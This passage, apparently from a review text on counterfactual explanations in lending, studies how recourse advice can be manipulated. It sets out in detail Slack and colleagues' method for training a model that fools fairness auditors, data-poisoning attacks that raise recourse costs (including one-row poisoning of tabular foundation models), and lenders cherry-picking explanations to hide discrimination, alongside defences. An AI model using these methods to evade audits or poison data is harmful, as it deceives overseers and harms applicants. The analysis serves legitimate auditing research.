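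The cost of honouring the advice depends on how much the model has changed. Suppose the model's output f is a fair estimate of the probability that she will repay, and the lender normally requires 50%. If the lender switches to the equally good formula above, she has a 48% chance of repaying after 2 more years, and honouring the advice costs little. Under the worst model from the ROAR example, she has a 32% chance. Approving her could then hurt both her and the lender, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn. A lender could limit the damage by promising approval unless the new estimate falls below, say, 40%, and telling applicants about this exception from the start.

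The promise also has to last long enough for the applicant to follow the advice. A one-year promise doesn't help someone who has to wait two years, so the lender would have to extend it or suggest something quicker, such as 8 thousand more in income and 1 more year.

The promise should also cover a range of outcomes, such as "an income of at least 40 thousand and at least 5 years of employment". This is easy with the loan model because more income or employment never hurts an applicant's chances. If the approved range has gaps, as in the earlier credit-use example, the lender would have to check the whole range before making the promise, or agree to approve people in the gaps.

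Applicants would mostly depend on lenders to make such promises voluntarily. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework covering cases where a model update makes earlier advice harder to carry out.

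## Can a model be trained so that its explanations hide unequal treatment?

A model can be trained this way, at least if it is a neural network and the counterfactuals come from some widely used search methods. An auditor can use counterfactuals to check, for example, whether women who are refused a loan have to do more than refused men to get one. Slack and colleagues trained models that pass or nearly pass this check while allowing the lender to give one group advice that is much easier to follow.

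### Recourse disparity as a fairness test

The auditor runs the same search for every refused applicant in two groups and compares the average costs. Write R(x) for the counterfactual that the search returns for applicant x. Slack and colleagues call a model recourse fair if

|C_P − C_F| ≤ τ.

C_P is the average of d(x, R(x)) over refused members of the protected (historically disadvantaged) group. C_F is the same average for the other group, called the favoured group here. The recourse disparity is the difference between C_P and C_F, and τ is the largest disparity the auditor accepts.

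A disparity can arise even if the model doesn't use group membership. Suppose that women refused by the loan model fall short by 1.2 points on average and refused men by 0.6, because more women have had career breaks. On average, the refused women then need 3 more years of employment and the refused men 1.5. In units of spread, these changes are 1.5 and 0.75, so the disparity is 0.75. Ustun and colleagues found that the size of the required change can differ in this way for a model trained on German credit data without gender. They compared only men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk.

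Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, trained classifiers with a limit on the disparity in recourse between groups, to prevent systems from offering one group only token recourse. They measured recourse by the distance to the nearest approved point. A formula gives this distance for a linear model, but for a neural network an auditor usually has to search for an approved point and accept whatever the search finds. That point may be much further away than the nearest one, and the attack exploits this difference.

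Researchers still use counterfactuals to test for discrimination. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, list more than ten such studies and build a counterfactual generator that aims to meet two of the audit measures. The first, equal effectiveness, requires a set of suggested changes to work for similar shares of both groups. The second, equal choice, requires both groups to have the same number of broadly useful changes. On three data sets, the shares of each group that could get approved differed by at most 11.1 percentage points, usually by much less. Such a generator could make an unequal model look fair, so Ezzeddine and colleagues first train the classifier to treat the groups similarly.

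An audit's result also depends on the search method, even without deliberate manipulation. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared three methods on five data sets, four of them about credit. Disparities against the disadvantaged group, the only kind they counted, were close to zero with MOC, a genetic search, but significantly larger when the search returned the nearest approved case. The type of model made no significant difference, though a comparison across five data sets could easily miss a real difference (for distance, p was 0.058).

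Cavus and Yardimci also tested whether making a model's decisions fairer makes its recourse fairer. Giving more weight to under-represented outcomes in training often brought the groups' approval rates closer together, but it raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. A lender that equalises approval rates therefore still has to check recourse separately.

### What an average gap leaves out

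Equal average costs among refused applicants can hide unequal treatment if the lender refuses one group more often. Suppose refused men and refused women both face an average cost of 1.0, but the lender refuses 60% of women and 20% of men. Averaged over all applicants, the cost is 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging over all applicants.

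They also propose a stricter measure, social burden, which counts only the people whom the lender should have approved in the first place:

social burden = average cost for wrongly refused applicants × share of qualified applicants refused.

A lender can close the gap between two groups by making recourse harder for the group that had it easier, without helping either group. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore measure the burden of the worst-off group as well as the gap. Their training method, MISOB, gives more weight to qualified people for whom recourse would be difficult. On census data with Wachter's algorithm, it reduced the burden of the worse-off gender from 1.29 to 0.79 without lowering accuracy. Both men and women were better off, but the gap between them grew from 0.04 to 0.21, so the result would look worse if judged by the gap alone.

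### How the attack works

Slack and colleagues imagine a dishonest model owner who wants to favour one group, and an auditor who checks whether the changes suggested to one group are harder than those suggested to the other. The owner trains the model together with a perturbation δ, a small change to the data that is the same for everyone in the favoured group. The auditor runs the counterfactual search on applicants' real data and finds that the suggested changes are about equally hard for both groups. But when someone in the favoured group asks for advice, the owner adds δ to their data before running the same search, and the search returns a much easier change. In the paper's illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

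The attack works because hill-climbing methods can stop at a local optimum. In the earlier example of a loss curve with two valleys, an applicant at 0.1 gets the counterfactual at 2, a change of 1.9. With δ = −0.2, the search starts at −0.1 and ends at −1, which is only 1.1 from the applicant's real position. Although ordinary training can produce such curves by accident, the dishonest owner shapes them deliberately, so that searches from real data tend to end in distant valleys and searches from x + δ in near ones.

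Training has two stages. The first adjusts both δ and the model's weights to minimise

classification loss + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ),

where both averages are over refused members of the favoured group. The classification loss keeps the model accurate, the second term pushes the model to approve x + δ, and the third keeps δ small. If this stage succeeds, δ is itself a small change that would get most of these people approved, and the owner only has to make sure that the auditor's search misses it.

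The second stage keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

classification loss + C_Fδ + (C_P − C_F)², subject to C_Fδ < C_P.

C_Fδ is the favoured group's average cost when the search starts from x + δ. The owner measures this cost from the real x, because the person has to start there. Minimising C_Fδ makes the secret advice easy to follow, and minimising the squared term brings the auditor's two averages closer together.

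To adjust the weights, the owner has to know how the search's answer moves when the weights change. Slack and colleagues derive this without looking inside the search program. If the search has finished, the slope of its loss is zero at R(x). For a single feature, a small change in the weights then moves the answer by

−(change in the slope at R(x)) / (curvature at R(x)).

In the two-valley example, the curvature at 2 is 6. If a change in the weights adds 0.6 to the slope, the valley moves by about −0.1, to 1.9. With many features, the curvature is a matrix that the program must invert, which is feasible for tabular data. If the search stops before the slope reaches zero, the calculation is only approximate.

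### What the experiments found

Slack and colleagues attacked four hill-climbing methods: Wachter's algorithm, a sparse variant of it, prototype guidance and DiCE. They trained a separate neural network with four layers of 200 units against each method, and measured the results on cases kept out of training.

The experiments used two data sets. Communities and Crime describes American communities with 99 features, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. The protected group is communities with a black majority, and the desired prediction is low risk. The second data set is German credit. Women are the protected group, and the search for counterfactuals uses seven numerical features.

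The table gives average costs on Communities and Crime. An ordinarily trained network, which was 81.2% accurate, serves as the baseline.

| Method attacked | Ordinary model: protected, favoured | Manipulated model: protected, favoured | Favoured group with δ | Accuracy of manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's algorithm | 22.7, 19.1 | 35.7, 35.3 | 1.8 | 80.9% |
| Sparse variant | 30.8, 27.3 | 54.2, 52.1 | 22.6 | 77.9% |
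| Prototype guidance | 23.1, 19.2 | 22.4, 22.7 | 8.5 | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 36.3, 11.9 | 49.6, 42.6 | 9.6 | 81.1% |

An auditor using Wachter's algorithm would find almost no disparity, but applying the perturbation δ cuts the favoured group's recourse cost 20-fold. With the other methods, the cut is between 2.3-fold and 4.5-fold. The 20-fold figure is a reduction for the favoured group, although Ezzeddine and colleagues cite it as an increase of up to 20 times for marginalised groups.

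The 20-fold figure overstates what the favoured group gains, because the manipulated model first makes that group's recourse look harder. Compared with the ordinary model, δ reduces the change required of the favoured group by a factor of 11 for Wachter's algorithm, 2.3 for prototype guidance and only about 1.2 for the other two. With DiCE, the favoured group already had a large advantage under the ordinary model, and the attack mostly conceals it. It still leaves a disparity of 7.0, which a strict auditor might not accept.

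The protected group is also worse off in three of the four cases. With Wachter's algorithm, its average cost rises from 22.7 to 35.7, so the attack closes the visible gap in the way Barrainkua and colleagues warn about. An auditor who trained an ordinary model on the same data could notice that costs were suspiciously high for everyone. This check would not work for prototype guidance, where the protected group's cost hardly changed.

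The perturbation δ is hard to spot. For Wachter's algorithm, its changes add up to 0.80 standard deviations across all 99 features. It also works only on the model trained to respond to it. Adding δ before searching on the ordinary model slightly raised the favoured group's cost, from 19.1 to 21.4. Checking whether the advice is realistic would not help the auditor either, because the counterfactuals found with δ resembled real low-risk communities more closely than the ordinary model's did.

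For German credit, Slack and colleagues report reductions of 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold, but some of the published figures are inconsistent. For prototype guidance, the table gives a disparity of 0.06, although the average costs it lists, 10.51 and 13.98, differ by 3.47. The strongest evidence for the attack therefore comes from the data about communities, not borrowers. Another test, using DiCE on census data for about 33,000 people, gave a 2.1-fold reduction.

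### What the owner has to control

The owner has to know which search method the auditor will use, because training runs that method repeatedly. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic, since regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a model trained to fool one method would also fool another. An auditor could choose at random from several methods, so the owner would need a model that fools all of them.

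The owner also has to control the advice that applicants receive, know which group each applicant belongs to, and add δ only for the favoured group. Without δ, both groups would get similarly difficult advice. If the owner added δ for everyone, the protected group might get easier advice too, but the published tables don't report how difficult its advice would be in that case. The experiments therefore show that an owner can use such a model to treat the groups unequally, but not that only one group has an easy way to be approved under the model.

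This also makes the attack riskier for the owner than it first appears. A program that alters men's data but not women's before generating advice is direct evidence of discrimination if an investigator finds it. An owner willing to take that risk could send women worse advice without manipulating the model, but an auditor who ran the search independently would then find the better advice that women should have received. With the manipulated model, the auditor would not find it, because running the search on unaltered data gives everyone difficult advice.

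*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an earlier attack on SHAP and LIME, in which the owner pairs a biased classifier with a detector that recognises an auditor's queries and sends them to a harmless classifier. An auditor could expose that scheme by comparing the answers with the lender's real decisions. With δ, the same model makes the decisions in both situations, and only the advice differs.

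### Which methods does the result not cover?

Slack and colleagues exclude MACE and FACE because neither climbs towards a local optimum. There is strong reason to expect the attack to fail against an exact method such as MACE. With Wachter's algorithm, the manipulated model has approved points at an average distance of 1.8 from the favoured group's real data. An exact search with the same distance measure and permitted changes would find these points or closer ones, so the auditor would measure an average distance of at most 1.8 for this group instead of 35.3. The auditor would then find a disparity unless the protected group had equally close approved points.

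MACE can't audit the networks in these experiments because their units follow a smooth curve (tanh) that it can't split into simple alternatives. With 800 units, the networks would probably also be too large for it. Exact solvers do work for linear models and many tree ensembles. A lender that uses one of these models can give the auditor exact distances, so regulators have a reason to prefer them where they are accurate enough. Slack and colleagues tested neither type and leave decision trees as a question for further research.

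The argument that FACE can be manipulated is weaker. FACE returns only real past cases, so a model's owner can't hide an easy counterfactual in a region without data. But the owner still decides which past cases the model approves, and the experiments don't show whether the owner could exploit this through training.

### Defences and their price

The simplest defence is to start the search somewhere the owner did not prepare for. Slack and colleagues tried three alternatives on Communities and Crime. For Wachter's algorithm, they got these results:

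| Where the search starts | Cost reduction from δ | Accuracy of manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| The real data | 20.1-fold | 80.9% |
| The average of the approved cases | 16.9-fold | 81.4% |
| A random point | 4.3-fold | 80.2% |
| The real data plus random noise | 1.2-fold | 75.3% |

Adding noise to the starting point of the search almost eliminates the advantage, and Slack and colleagues describe the lower accuracy as a drawback of doing so. But the starting point cannot change the decisions of an existing model, so the 75.3% must be the accuracy of a network they trained to beat the noisy search. If so, only the dishonest owner's model becomes less accurate, and an auditor can add noise without reducing the accuracy of an honest lender's model.

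Adding noise to the search makes the advice less stable for honest users. The noise shifts each feature by 0.8 standard deviations on average, or about 80 in total over 99 features, so two searches for the same applicant can produce different advice. This matters little to an auditor who averages over many people, but a lender should not give applicants advice that depends on chance. Auditors can add noise to their own searches without asking lenders to do the same.

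A random starting point is less dependable. For the sparse variant, it increased the reduction from 2.3-fold to 7.4-fold, whereas noise nearly eliminated the reduction. With prototype guidance and noise, the favoured group got worse advice with δ than without it.

The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. When Slack and colleagues removed features from the search, ten at a time until 59 were left, the advantage from δ shrank and the model's accuracy hardly changed. This result is encouraging for lending, where applicants can change only a few features anyway. It also fits the smaller effects on German credit, though those figures are less reliable. But the auditor may leave out a feature that real applicants could change easily, and so overestimate how much they would have to change to get a better decision.

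The third defence, a smaller model, would also make honest lenders' decisions less accurate. With a quarter of the parameters, the network left its owner much less able to hide easy counterfactuals, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. A lender would probably not accept so many more wrong decisions to make an audit more trustworthy, and many of the people it wrongly refused would need recourse.

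None of these defences involves checking what applicants were told. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) argue that an auditor can't detect manipulation from an interface the audited company controls alone. They propose comparing the interface with an independent source, which doesn't have to match it perfectly. For recourse, that source could be the letters sent to refused applicants. An auditor who found an average cost of 35 in the official test and 2 in the favoured group's letters would know something was wrong, even without knowing δ.

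The auditor would have to collect the letters from applicants, because a dishonest lender could choose which ones to hand over. The test data has the same problem. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company allowed to publish its own data as proof of fairness can fool auditors with a biased sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how well statistical tests detect such doctored samples, and describes fairness auditing as an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to catch them.

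## Can altered training data make recourse more expensive?

Someone who can only add records to the training data can also make recourse harder, even without controlling the training objective as the dishonest owner in the last section did. This is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt et al., first released in 2024) describes the attack. The attacker has black-box access to the model, can run a program that finds close counterfactuals, and can add records to the training data, but does not control the training code.

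Suppose the added records move the constant in the loan formula from −4 to −4.4. Our applicant's score falls from −0.8 to −1.2, so she needs 3 more years of employment instead of 2, or 24 thousand more in income instead of 16 thousand. The lender is still giving honest advice, because 3 years is the shortest wait that would get her approved under the new model, and nothing in the letter she receives would look wrong.

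### Who is affected

Artelt and colleagues call a set of added records P poisonous if it raises the average cost of recourse for the people the attacker targets:

average cost with the model trained on D and P > average cost with the model trained on D,

where D is the original data. The effect is local if the target is one person or a few similar people, and global if it is everyone the model refuses. A subgroup effect is in between and targets, for example, refused women.

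The attacker also wants P to be small, to resemble real data, to leave other people's costs unchanged and to keep the model accurate. These aims conflict, because moving the boundary farther from refused applicants also puts some previously approved people on the refused side. With the constant at −4.4, the score of past applicant E from the FACE example (36 thousand and 6 years) drops from 0.20 to −0.20, so the lender would now refuse that person.

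### Two cases with a proof

The first theorem is about the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the decision of the most similar training record. According to the theorem, adding a refused record at the point on the decision boundary closest to a refused applicant raises her cost of recourse. For example, if the only approved record has 40 thousand and 7 years, the boundary is halfway between that record and our applicant, at 5 years. A refused record at 5 years moves the boundary to 6, so she has to wait 3 years instead of 2. Another at 6 years moves it to 6.5, but repeating this can never move it past the approved record at 7.

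The theorem assumes a single closest boundary point. If a second point is just as close, she can go there instead without moving any farther, and if it is only slightly farther away, the attacker gains very little.

The second theorem covers linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary in the middle of the widest possible gap, called the margin. If a straight line can separate the training data perfectly, filling the refused side of the margin with refused records raises the cost of recourse for every refused applicant. Suppose the closest refused records score −0.8 under the loan formula and the closest approved ones score 0.8. If refused records now extend almost to a score of 0, the middle of the remaining gap is at about 0.4, which is equivalent to changing the formula's constant to −4.4.

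Artelt and colleagues expect that a small subset of these records is often enough, but a badly chosen subset can tilt the boundary and bring it closer to a refused record. For example, if one refused record is at (−1, 0) and one approved record is at (1, 0), the boundary lies halfway between them. Adding a second refused record at (0, 1) makes the boundary diagonal and reduces the first refused record's straight-line distance to it from 1 to 0.71.

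### The general method

For other classifiers, Artelt and colleagues use the same idea without a proof. They place records labelled "refused" at the boundary or just past it, close to real refused applicants:

1. Estimate how far each targeted applicant is from the boundary by computing a counterfactual.
2. Pick an applicant at random, favouring those close to the boundary.
3. Compute several different counterfactuals x′ for this applicant. The experiments use three, from DiCE.
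4. Add refused records at x + α(x′ − x) for several values of α, starting at 1.
5. Repeat until there are enough records, then let the model's owner train on the enlarged data.

For our applicant, the counterfactual of 2 more years gives a refused record with 40 thousand and 5 years at α = 1, and one with 40 thousand and 6 years at α = 1.5. (The pseudocode in the first version by Artelt and colleagues labels the added records as approved, which would move the boundary towards the applicants. The revision corrects this.)

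Artelt and colleagues consider the method's need for counterfactuals its main limitation. But a lender may give attackers these counterfactuals when it explains its refusals. *The Dark Side of Explanations* (2023) demonstrates how attackers can use counterfactual explanations against recommender systems. They train a copy of the system on data derived from the explanations, then use the copy to design fake user profiles that poison the original.

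### What the experiments found

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on German credit data (1,000 applicants, seven numerical features), medical data about 442 diabetes patients, and Communities and Crime (1,994 records, 100 features). They trained linear support vector machines, random forests and neural networks using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, using a different fifth for testing each time. The table gives the median increase in the cost of recourse, measured as the sum of absolute changes, when the attack targets everyone. The percentages show how much poisoned data they added.

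| Classifier and data | Nearest training sample, 10% | DiCE, 10% | Prototype guidance, 20% | FACE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, credit | 4.94 | 7.59 | 8.33 | −0.91 |
| Support vector machine, diabetes | 2.28 | 2.23 | 2.46 | −0.03 |
| Support vector machine, crime | 9.81 | 9.45 | 14.22 | 15.24 |
| Random forest, credit | 3.56 | 4.90 | 6.05 | 2.35 |
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
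| Random forest, crime | 4.32 | 6.85 | 13.65 | 11.17 |
| Neural network, credit | 1.06 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 2.36 |
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Neural network, crime | 5.18 | 6.65 | 9.04 | 11.81 |

With 10% poisoned data, the cost of recourse rose in every setting for DiCE and for the nearest training sample, and with 20% it rose in every setting for prototype guidance. With FACE, it fell in three of nine settings even at 40%. On the credit data, attacks on the first three methods raised the cost most for the linear model and least for the neural network. The figures for the crime data are larger partly because they add up changes over many more features.

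The attack also made the classifiers less accurate, and the loss grew with the number of poisoned records. The loss was larger for global attacks than for subgroup or local ones. A lender could notice it by testing the model on data the attacker can't reach. If the poisoned records also end up in the test set, the model will look more accurate than it is, because it was trained to reject those cases.

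For local attacks, Artelt and colleagues targeted refused test cases one at a time. Each case requires a new round of poisoning and training, so they tried this only with a neural network on the diabetes data. They again report a significant increase in the cost of recourse.

### Targeting one group is harder

In the subgroup tests, Artelt and colleagues built the poisoned records from members of one protected group and measured how much the gap between the two groups' median costs grew. They used more poisoned data than in the global tests for DiCE (40%) and prototype guidance (50%). The gap grew in 35 of 36 settings, but five of the increases were 0.12 or less. The measure also doesn't show which group had the higher median cost, so a wider gap doesn't prove that the targeted group was worse off.

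Artelt and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the overlap between the groups. A theorem in the first version helps explain why. If one person's lowest cost rises to 1.5 and another refused person is 0.2 away, the second person's cost must be at least 1.3, because otherwise the first person could reach the same approved point for less than 1.5. An attacker therefore can't raise costs sharply for women without also affecting men with similar finances.

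With a linear model, the attack can fail to widen the gap between groups. In the earlier example, refused women needed 3 more years on average and refused men 1.5. Moving the constant to −4.4 raises these averages to 4 and 2.5 for the same people, so everyone is worse off but the gap is still 1.5 years.

### Is 10% a small amount?

Artelt and colleagues tested amounts of poisoned data from 5% to 70%. In their tables, the amounts needed for a significant increase in the cost of recourse range from 10% to 50%, which makes it hard to accept their conclusion that a relatively small amount is enough. On the credit data, each model trains on 800 real applicants, so 10% means at least 80 fake ones and 50% means at least 400. At 10%, a lender with 30,000 past customers would have to overlook 3,000 fake records.

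An outsider could hardly insert that many records, because a lender's training data normally record whether borrowers repaid, so the outsider would have to take out thousands of loans and default on them. More realistic attackers are people who supply or handle data in bulk, such as a company that sells credit records, a bank that contributes to a shared pool, or an employee who can edit the database. Artelt and colleagues point instead to large models trained on public internet data that nobody can check in detail, but lenders do not usually build credit models this way.

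The theorems look more alarming than the experiments because they deal with classifiers in which a single record can determine the boundary. Most models average over many records near the boundary, so the unaltered records limit how far altered records can shift it.

### Do plausible counterfactuals help?

It took more poisoned data to raise the cost of recourse under FACE and prototype guidance, which both aim for plausible counterfactuals, than under the other two methods. Artelt and colleagues therefore suggest that plausibility constraints may make recourse more stable. Any such protection is partial at best, since costs under FACE still rose by 11 to 15 on the crime data. Plausibility also doesn't explain why the nearest-training-sample method, which always returns a real case, was vulnerable at 10% poisoning.

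With FACE, the poisoned records may be helping the applicants, because FACE's paths can pass through refused cases. Suppose an attacker adds a refused record with 40 thousand and 5 years to the FACE example. This record links our applicant to E, whom FACE couldn't reach before. If the retrained model still approves E, the path to E has a weight of 1.4, compared with 1.7 for the path to C, the previous answer. FACE now returns E, and the summed change falls from 2.3 to 1.9. Artelt and colleagues say only that FACE probably requires a different attack, which might be much more effective.

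### Finding the poisoned records

Artelt and colleagues tried to find the poisoned records with two standard outlier detectors, isolation forest and local outlier factor, after calibrating both on clean data. The flagged records were often poisoned, but the detectors missed so many others that flagging records at random, at the true poisoning rate, would have found more. This is unsurprising, because an applicant with 40 thousand and 5 years is ordinary, and only the outcome attached to the record is false.

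Artelt, Sharma and colleagues published the journal version in *Information Fusion* in February 2026. It adds tests of data sanitisation, which tries to clean the training set before use, and also concludes that existing defences fail to detect the poisoned records. It extends the attack beyond lending and medicine to a system that explains alarms in water distribution networks.

A more promising approach is to search for the records that make recourse expensive, whether or not they look unusual. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) score each training record by its effect on the average cost of recourse. They shuffle the data, train a neural network one record at a time, and measure how the cost changes after each step. Computing counterfactuals at every step would take too long, so they approximate the cost by the difference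 between the network's raw scores for the two classes. A record's score is its average effect over many rounds, and a high score means that the record tends to make recourse more expensive.

Artelt and Hammer then removed between 1% and 30% of the records, starting with the highest scores, and retrained the network. On diabetes and German credit data, the average cost of recourse fell significantly in almost all cases. Removing random records, or those that mattered most for accuracy, often raised the cost. Removing records by a version of the score for the gap in cost between two groups also narrowed that gap on the credit data, though they tested this only on the split with the largest gap.

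Artelt and Hammer did not test the method on poisoned data. It scores records one at a time, so it could miss a poisoner who adds many similar records that may each have little effect. They leave the joint influence of groups of records to future work. An honest record of a borrower who narrowly qualified and then defaulted also makes recourse more expensive. Deleting such records would make the model too generous, and accuracy did fall in the experiments. It is therefore better to use the scores to choose which records a person should check than to delete records automatically.

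If the likely attacker is a data supplier, a lender can also retrain the model once per supplier, leaving out that supplier's records each time, and compare the resulting advice. If our applicant needs 3 more years when one company's data is included and 2 when it is left out, the lender should check that company's records for the reason. The company may simply have riskier customers.

### When one record is enough

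Far fewer poisoned records may be enough to manipulate tabular foundation models, a newer type of model. These models use a table of labelled past cases for each prediction rather than training on a lender's data, so a false record takes effect as soon as it is in the table. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced one row of such a table with an exact copy of the case to be predicted, but with the wrong label. Across 30 data sets, this reversed an average of 53% of correct predictions for TabICL and 65% for TabPFN. Three copies reversed almost all of them. The tables had up to 2,400 rows, and predictions for other cases hardly changed.

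Among models trained in the usual way, the same false copies reversed a random forest's predictions almost every time but had little effect on a logistic regression, where a single record barely moves the decision boundary.

Alparslan measured changed decisions, not the cost of recourse, but an attacker could use changed decisions to raise that cost. If the attacker knew that the lender had told our applicant to reach 40 thousand and 5 years, they could add a refused record with exactly those values to the training data. When she applied again two years later, the model might refuse her even though she had followed the advice. She might avoid this by earning slightly more than the advice required, since the attack relies on exact copies.

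Checking the table for duplicates of the applicant before each prediction would expose this simple version of the attack. Alparslan also recommends restricting who can write to the table and recording which rows each prediction used, because an attacker can delete the false row after the lender decides.

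## What can a provider conceal by choosing which counterfactual to show?

A lender that explains a refusal can usually choose among many true counterfactuals, and its choice can hide a factor in the decision from the applicant. Suppose the loan formula secretly adds 0.8 points for men. Our applicant is 0.8 points short, so she would get the loan if she were a man. She would also get it with 2 more years of employment, or with 16 thousand more in income. If the lender mentions only the 2 years, she receives correct and usable advice but never learns that the lender favours men.

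The provider is the party that generates and discloses the explanations, in this case the lender. Unlike the manipulations in the last two sections, choosing which counterfactual to show requires neither a specially trained model nor false records.

### How much choice does a provider have?

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured this disagreement on 40 data sets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each, then explained both models' decisions on 200 test cases per data set. They used ten counterfactual methods, as well as SHAP and Anchors, which finds rules that keep the decision the same. This produced 192,000 explanations.

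One case from the census data is a 26-year-old widow with a predicted income below $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a counterfactual for her. Six changed her sex or race. The other three changed neither, and in two of them the only change was a capital gain of $8,614. A provider who wanted to avoid the subject of sex and race could show her one of these three.

Brughmans and colleagues calculated two shares for each case:

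exclusion = features that at least one counterfactual leaves unchanged / all features

span = features that at least one counterfactual changes / all features

With all ten methods available, the average exclusion was 99.6% for both types of model, so a provider could keep almost any feature out of the explanation. The average span was lower, at 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks, so providers have less freedom to include a feature of their choice, for example to make it look decisive. On German credit data, exclusion was 100% and span was about 60%.

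The 99.6% covers all features, not just sensitive ones, and it would be high even if the methods agreed, because most counterfactuals change few features. With the random forests, the sparsest method changed 16% of the features on average, so a provider using only that method would already leave out 84%. Access to all ten methods reduces the share the provider cannot leave out from 16% to 0.4%.

The type of model hardly affected these results, but the type of method did. The six methods that aim for plausible counterfactuals had a span of 57% to 59%, compared with 36% to 37% for the four that only look for small changes. Part of the gap may exist because the first group has more methods. But plausible counterfactuals also change more features, so a provider required to show plausible ones would still be able to choose among them.

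A provider can choose which counterfactual to show even if it uses only one method. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) that it can change the method's settings or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until a convenient answer appears. DiCE can return several counterfactuals at once, so a provider using it can pick one. The provider can also prevent DiCE from changing demographic features, and the results will then never reveal discrimination. Goethals and colleagues expect providers to do such things to avoid liability, promote their beliefs or increase profits.

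### Can one method meet every reasonable requirement?

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method meets every reasonable requirement. They state nine requirements, or axioms, and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model. A regulator therefore cannot end the disagreement by prescribing a method that meets them all.

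One of the conflicts is about how widely a counterfactual applies. "5 years of employment" would get our applicant approved at her present income, but it would not help someone who earns 10 thousand. "10 years of employment" leads to approval at any income. Amgoud and Cooper call the first weakly valid and the second strongly valid. They prove that a method can't always find a strongly valid counterfactual made up only of values the applicant does not already have.

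For example, suppose a model approves people who have exactly one of two features, A and B. There is no strongly valid answer for someone with neither, because "have A" fails if the person also gains B, "have B" fails if the person also gains A, and "have both" leads to a refusal.

The same model refuses people with neither feature and people with both, so every possible value of each feature already belongs to some refused person. The provider therefore can't give all refused people the same explanation and also tell each of them only about values they lack.

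The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual, and almost all existing methods produce the type that is weakly valid for one person. A regulator could require that type, but the ten methods that Brughmans and colleagues compared would still produce different counterfactuals, because the axioms do not specify how to measure distance or how many features to change.

### A definition of cherry-picking

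Picking one of several true counterfactuals is unavoidable, so a definition has to separate ordinary selection from abuse. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, do this by comparing the provider's choice with the provider's own rule. The definition has three parts:

- The admissible set contains every counterfactual that one of the provider's methods returns for one of its models. If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) counts as a separate method.
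- The utility function u(x, e) scores each counterfactual e for the applicant x, for example by how few features it changes.
- A fixed rule breaks ties, so that every counterfactual has its own rank.

A counterfactual e is then cherry-picked if

rank(e) > 1,

which means that another member of the admissible set ranks higher. "Utility" here refers to the provider's criterion and not to the applicant's benefit.

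When several counterfactuals tie under the provider's criterion, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is shown. In the example with the secret bonus, three counterfactuals each change one feature: being a man, 2 more years, and 16 thousand more income. A lender that prefers the fewest changes can therefore show any of them. Hinns and colleagues do not treat a tie as evidence of cherry-picking, but they regard frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too coarse.

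In their main example, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The admissible set has five counterfactuals. The best value in each of the last two columns is in bold.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | **2** | 1.044 |
| 2 | 30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
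| 3 | 26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | **1.025** |
| 4 | 35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| 5 | 30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The lender really ranks counterfactuals by fewest changes, which puts counterfactual 1 first, but showing it would reveal that gender matters. To hide this, the lender shows counterfactual 3 and claims to rank by straight-line distance. It scales income and age so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the six cases (the applicant and the five counterfactuals), and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. Counterfactual 3 then has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, and counterfactual 1 has a slightly larger distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044.

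Straight-line distance is a respectable criterion, so nothing looks wrong. But the lender deceives by choosing it after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider omits the criterion it really used.

The new ranking is sensitive to the choice of distance measure and scaling. If we sum the changes instead of using the straight-line distance, counterfactuals 1 and 3 tie at 1.3. If the lender scaled the features over all its customers, with incomes from 0 to 200,000 and ages from 20 to 70, counterfactual 1 would be slightly closer than counterfactual 3. A dishonest provider can therefore also choose the scaling afterwards to get the ranking it wants.

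Counterfactual 3 is also better advice, since the applicant can look for a permanent job but is unlikely to change her gender to get a loan. An honest lender that searches only for changes to actionable features would show her the same counterfactual. If the lender states this restriction openly, it is not cherry-picking under the definition, yet she learns no more about the discrimination than she would from a dishonest lender. The definition can be used to identify providers who depart from their own rule, but not to judge whether the rule hides too much.

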